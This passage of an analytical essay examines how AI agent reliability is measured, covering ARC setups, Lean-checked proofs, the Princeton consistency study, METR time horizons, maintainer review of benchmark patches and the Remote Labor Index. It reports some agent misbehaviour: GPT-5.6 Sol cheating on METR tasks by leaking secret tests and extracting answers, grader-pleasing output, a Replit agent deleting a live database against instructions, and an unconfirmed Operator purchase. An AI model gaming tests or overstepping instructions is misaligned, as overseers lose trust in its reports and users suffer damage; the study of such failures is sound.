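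But the adapted setup resembles real use only in its software. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike a muddled letter about irregular income, and ARC Prize warns that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that most of the feedback he saw on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative. In his account, the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. People who post their reactions are not a representative sample, so we can't estimate a failure rate from his post. It does suggest that a model can score perfectly on the games and still leave many users dissatisfied.

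Careless comparisons make the problem worse. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% on the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which uses the benchmark's own software. On that setup, the improvement was 55 points rather than 92. That is still a very large gain in two months, and ARC Prize called it a step change. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". ARC Prize said explicitly that it was not making that claim.

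### When one success is enough

For some tasks, the failures a presenter leaves out hardly matter. On November 23, 2026, for example, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026) describes the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The result concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, both use the same products, each containing one number from every row and column, but the determinant subtracts half of them and the permanent adds them all. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant of an n × n grid in roughly n³ steps. VP ≠ VNP means that the number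 of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n.

Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a formally written proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. A mathematician still has to confirm that the definitions and the final statement express the intended theorem, but this is a far smaller job than checking the argument. She doesn't have to trust the company or the model, or know how many earlier attempts there were.

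Suppose a model produces 1,000 wrong proofs and one right one. A human referee who accepts 1% of wrong proofs would let through about ten of them along with the right one, so a proof that passed would have only about a 9% chance of being correct. A checker that accepts no wrong proofs would pass only the right one, however many wrong ones the model produced.

A theorem also has to be proved only once. Anyone can copy the file and check the proof again, whereas the benefits office needs a new correct letter for every claimant. Failed proofs harm nobody, because the checker rejects them before anyone relies on them. They do use computing time, and they matter to someone deciding whether to pay for an attempt at the next theorem, because that decision depends on the model's reliability, which the existing proof does not establish.

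The same reasoning applies to human help. At the Astra launch, OpenAI published a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart. The best bound had stood at 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. OpenAI writes that Astra "helped establish" the new bound, which leaves open how the people and the model divided the work. That division matters for judging what Astra can do alone and for giving credit, but it doesn't affect whether the result is true.

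Few outputs are this easy to check. A program that passes its automatic tests may still fail on a case that nobody tested. Retrying against an imperfect checker can make things worse, because each new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. If the benefits office let a second AI model choose the best of 20 drafts, it might get the most persuasive letter instead of the correct one.

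### Dangerous capabilities

One success can also be enough to justify precautions when the capability is dangerous. A model that succeeds at a harmful task once in 200 attempts would be too unreliable to sell as a product, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and the failures may have few consequences for him. The harm falls on other people, who have no say in how many times he tries. Waiting for a precise success rate would leave them exposed.

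According to expert assessments that OpenAI describes, its model Astra could exploit previously unknown flaws in well-protected web browsers when run outside its usual safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It made the launch version refuse the more advanced attack tasks and strengthened its monitoring. The Next Web (2026) reports that concern about this capability had already delayed the release. OpenAI had benchmark scores as well as individual successes, but a single working attack on a well-protected browser would have been reason enough to hold the model back while testers learned more.

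OpenAI admits that its extra checks sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including that of people defending their own systems. A single success is therefore a better reason for restrictions that a company can relax later than for a permanent ban. Repeated tests can then establish how much skill and money an attacker would need. If the experts in the demonstration supplied all the difficult steps, the model may add little to what they could already do, and the company can loosen its restrictions sooner.

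### A test for the next demonstration

A viewer can decide whether a single demonstration is enough by asking whether the output can be checked, whether the task needs to succeed only once, and who bears the consequences of failure. Suppose an agent writes a script that renames 10,000 holiday photographs. The owner can run it on a duplicate folder and look through the results. If it fails, she deletes the duplicates and has lost a few minutes. She needs the script to work only once, for her own photographs, so she has no reason to ask how it performs for other people.

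One launch example in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* shows the model filling in a Form 1040, the American income tax return. An accountant can quickly check the form's arithmetic, but to find income the model left out, she has to go through the taxpayer's records, which may take as long as preparing the return. A taxpayer also needs a new return every year, and he pays the penalty if it is wrong. Before using the model, he should want to know how many returns like his it has prepared and how many were wrong.

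## Repeated runs: how consistent AI agents are

To tell the taxpayer how many returns an agent gets wrong, someone has to run it many times and count the errors. Most agent benchmarks report a single accuracy figure from one run of each task. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran 15 models five times on every task, then tested them again with reworded requests, failing tools and altered data formats. They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Results from METR, which estimates the length of tasks that agents can complete, suggest that reliability improves about as fast as capability. These findings conflict less than they seem to because the two groups measured different things.

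### The Princeton tests

Engineers who certify aircraft or nuclear reactors want to know more than a system's average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues took four properties from the standards of such industries and divided them into twelve measures.

| Property | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
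| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it is right, and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant, which typically require several steps of web browsing, calculation or reading files. People usually get more than 90% of such questions right. The study used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and looks up and changes bookings. The agent passes a task only if the database ends up exactly as it should. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the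 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Dropping the faulty tasks made the agents' confidence look more accurate, because an agent that solves a task and says so will seem overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

The models in the study range from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, which date from early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which date from April and May 2026. Where they could, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and server load. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have no temperature setting that users can change, so they ran on their defaults, which makes comparisons between the two kinds of model a little uneven. The models tested at zero may also be less consistent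 in products that use a higher temperature.

### Scoring consistency

To score outcome consistency, the researchers take the share of a task's five runs that succeeded, p̂, and calculate

consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

The overall consistency score is the average of the scores for each task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and would score 0 if the runs split evenly.

Suppose two agents each attempt three tasks five times. The first succeeds five times on one task, four times on another and twice on the last. Its accuracy is 11 out of 15, or 73%, and its consistency is 0.47, the average of its consistency scores on the three tasks (1, 0.36 and 0.04). The second agent always succeeds on two tasks and always fails on the third, so its accuracy is 67% and its consistency is 1. The manager of the benefits office might well prefer the second agent because she can plan for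 its failures.

The score rewards consistent failure as much as consistent success. An agent that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at every task has a consistency of 0.64. A better version that succeeds on 50% has a consistency of 0, although it is far more useful. Using only five runs also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run will score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs cannot split evenly and sometimes all have the same result by luck.

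Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. Some of the difference may instead come from weaker models failing the same tasks every time. The researchers give a similar explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions than on its easier ones.

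The agents also tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. A customer may not care, but an auditor who has to establish how an agent decided each refund cannot assume it followed the same procedure each time. Computing costs also varied between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA, which makes budgeting harder.

### Rewording, faults and confidence

To test robustness, the researchers had an older model, GPT-4o, write five versions of each request in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One GAIA-style question about the population of a capital city became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. According to the researchers, the airline desk in τ-bench offers few valid actions, so a slight misreading can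 do only limited damage, whereas on GAIA it may start the agent on a completely different web search.

The agents' accuracy hardly fell when the researchers renamed data fields, changed "14:00" to "2:00 PM", or injected timeouts, server errors and other faults into 20% of tool calls. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures well but do worse when a task is paraphrased.

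But although 20% of calls are faulty, most of the faults never reach the agent. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before the agent receives an error. Only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) get through, which is about 2% of all calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would have roughly a one in three chance of receiving any errors. The difference between the fault and paraphrasing results may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of the two tests as to the agents.

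Some of the clearest progress was in predictability. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. A well-calibrated agent is right, for example, on 80% of the tasks where it answers 80. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, but every model remained overconfident on τ-bench.

Calibration alone doesn't help a clerk decide which letters to check. An agent that is right 70% of the time and gives every letter a confidence score of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which letters are wrong. On GAIA, agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures has barely improved, and it has worsened in some of the newest models. On τ-bench it has generally improved, but it started very low. For most models, setting aside the τ-bench answers with the lowest confidence scores worked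 no better than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An office that planned to have clerks check only the letters with low confidence scores would need to test that plan first.

Safety also improved. On τ-bench, the researchers counted how often an agent changed something without permission, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped an identity check, or let a customer talk it into breaking the rules. The newest models committed markedly fewer violations, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. GPT-4o judged the violations, so any it missed or misread would make the counts less accurate.

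Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave out safety because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy climbed steadily on both. The score grew slowly partly because two of the three robustness measures are already close to their maximum and can add little more. The weak results on consistency and on telling right answers from wrong ones are therefore better evidence of a real problem than the slow growth in the overall score.

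### What the Princeton scores leave open

τ-bench is also a small test. It has only 26 tasks, so an agent that starts to fail one of them every time loses nearly four points of accuracy. The study used one scaffold per benchmark, and another might give different results. Princeton University's *HAL*, a wider leaderboard of agents, includes CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench after the HAL team replaced its own scaffold with one that uses Anthropic's Claude Code and corrected some grading errors. The team then declared the benchmark solved.

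The study has no results for models released after May 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and Princeton University has paused adding new models to HAL. The inconsistency probably extends beyond the 15 models tested, since Kimi-K3, which the study did not test, solved most of its business tasks at least once but solved few of them every time.

The scores are also not failure rates. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say they cannot yet calculate this for agents, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure, nobody can list everything an agent will be asked to do, and the software and data around it keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues offer their measures as a start, and point out that software engineers also counted defects for years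 before they had a theory of them. The manager therefore cannot convert a consistency score of 0.8 into a number of wrong letters per week. Pan and colleagues note a similar gap in reports from the field, which rarely record how much an AI system was used, so a failure rate usually cannot be calculated from them.

The Princeton group also argues that its measures could have given early warning of several public failures. In one, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The argument is plausible, since tests for rule-breaking are designed to catch such failures. But the researchers matched their measures to the failures after they happened and did not test the systems involved, so nobody knows whether the tests would have given warning in time.

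### How METR measures a time horizon

METR studies how the chance of success changes as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon to help people understand AI progress in terms of human work. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs the agent on each task, six times in its current procedure, and checks the runs for cheating. Finally it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

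chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the fraction to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which for β = 1 is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, very close to that ratio.

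A horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it would take someone new to the project. The agent usually finishes much sooner. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, since an employee who already knew the code would be faster.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column shows how many times longer the 50% horizon is.

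| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon. A buyer who wanted work done correctly four times out of five would have gained very little from Opus 4.6's longer 50% horizon.

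The estimates are also rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours. The version of the test introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

A few failures on easy tasks can make a model look better at long tasks than it is. METR (2026) examined how much its results depend on its own choices, and in one experiment it changed Opus 4.6's record to show success at every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks. Those failures would be almost impossible under a steep curve, so the fitted curve is shallow and extends too far to the right. Without them, the curve could drop more sharply, and the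 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the model is just very good at a few of them that involve optimising code.

### Above 16 hours

In May 2026, METR added a warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long. METR had just tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the result as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

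In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these three estimates robust.

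For a company that wants working software, 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three figures because it counts cheating as failure. But it may understate what the model can do, since the model might also have been able to solve those tasks without cheating. Other models had the same problem. According to Metavert, METR reported in May that on tasks longer than eight hours, review found at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

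METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the working week is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and the ratios in the table still hold, the 80% horizon would be between four and nine hours.

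The models did much worse on tasks requiring judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's main curve is based on work that a computer can grade, so it should not be extended to such tasks.

### Guessing the 99% horizon

An 80% horizon is still of limited use to an office that wants 99 correct letters in 100. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, so anyone who wants one has to extrapolate, and the result depends heavily on which curve they use.

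The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of success then decays like a radioactive element, with the 50% horizon T as its half-life:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon for a success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln p / ln 0.5. For a 99% success rate, the multiplier is 0.0145, so an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has a 99% horizon of about nine minutes.

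Ord thought this fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also suggested that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes, since success would decay in this way if a long task were a chain of steps and one bad step ruined it.

The human results did not quite fit a constant failure rate. People in METR's tests succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so at a constant failure rate they should have completed only 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. Another possible explanation he gave is that the sample mixed people of different ability. If weaker workers fail early, those still going after several hours are the stronger ones, and the failure rate falls even if nobody improves during the task.

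In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate as a description of agents. Gus Hamilton had fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number k:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

This is Ord's original model when k = 1. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was about 0.6 for AI models and significantly below 1 for each. It was about 0.37 for people.

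At the 99% horizon, (t/T)^0.6 equals 0.0145, so t/T is 0.0145^(1/0.6), or 0.00086. If the 50% horizon is ten hours, the 99% horizon is 31 seconds. The table compares the two curves for this agent.

| | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% horizon | 91 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | half a minute |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

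The correction makes agents look better on very long tasks and much worse on short ones. Nine minutes might be enough to look up a rule and work out a payment, but half a minute is barely enough to open the file.

METR's published horizons seem to fit a Weibull curve better than a constant failure rate. A constant failure rate implies that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies 6.6 times. The ratios for the six models above range from 4.3 to 10.3. But these ratios come from METR's fitted curve, which tends to overstate the 50% horizon and understate the 80% horizon, for the reason shown by METR's experiment with easy tasks. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its ratio would drop from 10.3 to 3.3, close to the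 3.1 implied by the constant failure rate Ord first proposed.

Testing the curves on unseen tasks doesn't show which one is right either. METR held back each family of similar tasks in turn, fitted the curves to the rest, and checked how well they predicted the missing results. The Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic did about equally well, yet Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as that of METR's curve. He slightly favours the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that nobody knows which is right.

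Fithian (2026) gives another reason to distrust all these extrapolations. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, he reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Cutting a 30-minute job down to five minutes may also do little for an agent's success rate, and a 99% horizon of a few minutes would fall in this range.

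METR's results for GPT-5 complicate Ord's explanation as well. On about two thirds of tasks close to the model's 50% horizon, six runs either all succeeded or all failed. If each run had an even chance of going wrong at some point, that would happen only 3% of the time. The outcome therefore depended more on the task than on luck during the run.

Ord anticipates this in a footnote to the original paper. Each task might have its own constant failure rate, and averaging over easy and hard tasks would produce an overall rate that falls with length. A k of 0.6 may therefore reflect differences between tasks rather than an agent becoming steadier as it works. An organisation would do better to find out which of its own tasks the agent always gets right than to rely on any general 99% horizon.

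### Does capability bring reliability?

Some people doubt that reliability needs separate measures. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and complete confidence in its answers is always justified. On this view, developers should make models more capable, and reliability will follow.

The arithmetic of outcome consistency partly supports them. Above 50% accuracy, the more accurate an agent is, the less inconsistent it can be. If its accuracy is A, its consistency cannot be lower than (2A − 1)², apart from sampling error. At 50% accuracy this minimum is 0, so the agent could be anything from erratic to perfectly consistent. The minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90%, and 0.96 at 99%.

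METR's trends support them too. In its original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Hamilton's analysis agrees with this, since k hardly changed as models improved and the whole curve stretched to the right. Each generation of models is therefore more reliable on tasks of a given length. On METR's January figures, the 50% horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the ratios in the first table of horizons imply that models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length roughly nine to fourteen months after reaching 50%.

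The wait for 99% reliability would be longer and far less certain. At the same pace, it would be a little over two years with a constant failure rate and more than three and a half with the Weibull curve. Similar trends at 50% and 80% make it reasonable to expect progress at 99%, but a buyer can't use them to predict when it will arrive. The trends also come from tidy tasks with automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

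Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection in an appendix. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable, but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and will stay so because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. As long as agents make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can still differ in how predictable their failures are. An agent can also score well with a benchmark's original wording and then do much worse when someone rephrases the request.

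The point about harder benchmarks is the weakest part of this reply, because the benefits office's letters do not become harder when researchers write a new test. If an agent's accuracy on those letters rose from 90% to 99.9%, its consistency would have to be at least 0.996, and the clerks would be wasting their time measuring it separately. Higher accuracy can eventually make a separate measure of consistency redundant for an organisation whose work stays much the same.

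It would not do so for all of them. At 99.9%, the office would still send a wrong letter about every two and a half weeks. The manager would want to know whether the agent had flagged that letter as doubtful, and whether the letter misspelt a name or stopped somebody's rent payment. She would also want to know whether the agent was as accurate with letters written in a second language, if the test contained few of them. She could not learn any of this from the accuracy figure, and the Princeton results on predictability and rewording give her good reason to ask.

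This also explains how both groups can be right. METR's horizons imply that agents become steadily more dependable on tasks of a given length. The Princeton study tested agents on tasks where they still sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and accuracy constrains consistency least on such tasks. People also tend to give better agents longer and harder work. If they always choose tasks near an agent's 50% horizon, it will keep failing about half the time however capable it becomes.

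How much inconsistency matters depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants became popular despite their inconsistency because a programmer reviews each suggestion before using it, and that a user who is brainstorming may want different answers each time. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable when it acts alone.

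## Judging AI output by the standards of the job

An agent's success rate depends on what the testers count as a success. If the benefits office marked only the sums, an agent could score 100% while writing letters that no clerk would sign, and running the test another 1,000 times would not reveal the problem.

### Automatic and expert grading

In automatic grading, software compares the output with a stored answer, runs tests on it, or has another AI model grade it. This is cheap enough for thousands of trials, but it covers only what someone thought to check. In expert grading, people who do the job decide whether they would accept the work. They notice faults nobody anticipated, but they are slow and expensive, they disagree, and they may judge work differently if they know an AI system produced it.

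Either kind of grader can pass bad work or reject good work. Let g be the share of an agent's work that the employer would accept, s the share of this acceptable work that the grader passes, and e the share of unacceptable work that it passes. Then

score = s × g + e × (1 − g)

Suppose clerks would accept 60% of an agent's letters, and an automatic grader passes 90% of the acceptable letters and 40% of the others. The agent scores 54% + 16% = 70%. That is only ten points too high, but 16 of every 70 letters that pass are unacceptable. A much weaker agent, with 20% acceptable letters, would score 50% with the same grader. The scores rank the agents correctly but shrink a 40-point difference to 20 points. If the grader passes a larger share of one agent's unacceptable letters than of the other's, even the ranking may be wrong.

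### What software maintainers accept

In a study published in March 2026, METR compared the two kinds of grading using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. In the benchmark, an agent writes a change to a project's code, and a program runs tests on the result. In a real project, a maintainer reviews each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the code.

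METR hired four active maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes that addressed 95 of the problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Five models wrote the changes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. All but 31 of the changes had passed the automatic tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. They accepted 32 of these (68%), so a change that was merged once may not pass a second review. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a 34% acceptance rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower on average than those from the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge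 roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

The 68% baseline is based on 47 changes, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%. METR's confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty, but the main result holds even at the low end of the range. METR's counts imply that the five models passed the tests on about 56% of their attempts and that the maintainers would have merged about 21% of attempts. Dividing 21% by a baseline of 55% gives about 38%, which is still about 18 points below the test pass rate.

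The adjustment could also make the models' scores too high or too low. It counts every rejection of a human change as a mistake but assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept one bad change in ten, the model with an adjusted score of 50% should score about 41%. But METR notes that maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted scores too low.

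The maintainers rejected changes mainly because the code quality was poor (for example, the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions), because the changes broke another part of the software, or because they did not properly fix the problem even though they passed the tests. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 produced only a few more acceptable changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected changes failed only on code quality. Untidy code may not matter to someone who needs a program to work once, but it matters to a maintainer, who may have to modify it years later.

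To check whether the maintainers were being too strict, METR also asked them how far each change had got towards being mergeable. The human changes averaged about 90% of the way, which suggests that maintainers often rejected them over small points. Even when METR counted any change more than 80% of the way as a success, the models' scores were still only about half as high as on the automatic tests.

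The comparison with people is unfair in that each model had only one attempt, while a human developer usually revises a change after reading a maintainer's comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects better instructions would fix many of the faults. The conditions were also slightly artificial, because the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the AI changes easier to accept.

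METR also found that the maintainers' scores were rising about ten points a year more slowly than the automatic ones. This is only weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the difference was small and well within the noise when METR counted only models that led the field at release, and it reversed in scikit-learn.

### Tests that reject good work

METR assumed that a change that failed the automatic tests would also have failed review. To check, it showed the maintainers the 31 failing changes, which covered 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid change on only one of those problems. This supports the assumption, but with so few problems, the true share of problems where the tests reject a valid change could be as high as 19%.

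Other benchmarks reject good work much more often. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks and was intended as a harder, more realistic successor to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had recommended switching to it after finding serious flaws in the older benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 to be broken. Experienced software engineers, five to each task, found 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

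Many of the faulty tests enforce details that the instructions never mention. For instance, a test might require the exact wording of an error message, so that a working program with different wording fails. Other tests check too little and pass incomplete work. The two reviews differed most over this fault, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agent-led review in 4.1%. An organisation that relied on AI agents to audit its tests might therefore miss many of those that pass incomplete work.

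The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have guessed the hidden requirements, its training data may have included the projects' code, or the tests may check too little. Only the ability to guess hidden requirements would be useful to a buyer, and only if the buyer's own projects had similar ones.

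### Projects that clients paid for

Tests based on paid work have a more natural standard, which is what the client would accept. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced a benchmark of this kind, developed by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total and covering over 6,000 hours of professional work. One client wanted a new 3D model of her engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

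The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges consider the agent's work at least as good.

When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Scale AI found that 45.6% of failed submissions were below the quality a client would accept, and 35.7% included incomplete or malformed files, such as videos that ended early. By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached that rate, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5.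 *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, explains that this figure came from only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the evaluation.

A rate of 15.8% on 240 projects has a margin of error of about five points, so the rise from 2.5% is far too large to be due to chance. Some of the rise came from the setup: the newer agents worked with a second agent that criticised each draft, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 a project, compared with $50 for the other two models. The Center for AI Safety says Fable 5 needed a larger budget because it costs more to run.

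The budget also affects practical value. The average project in the index earned a freelancer about $600. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, 240 attempts would cost $36,000 and produce 38 acceptable results, at almost $950 each. Many attempts cost less than the limit, so the real figure is lower, but a client would also have to pay somebody to find the 38 acceptable results among the 240. Fable 5 may also succeed mostly on cheaper projects, as Manus did in 2025, when its six successes earned $1,720 in total, or less than $290 each.

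Because human judges are slow, the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the work of the agent being tested. The Center adjusted this AI judge to match the human verdicts on four earlier models, then used it on two new ones.

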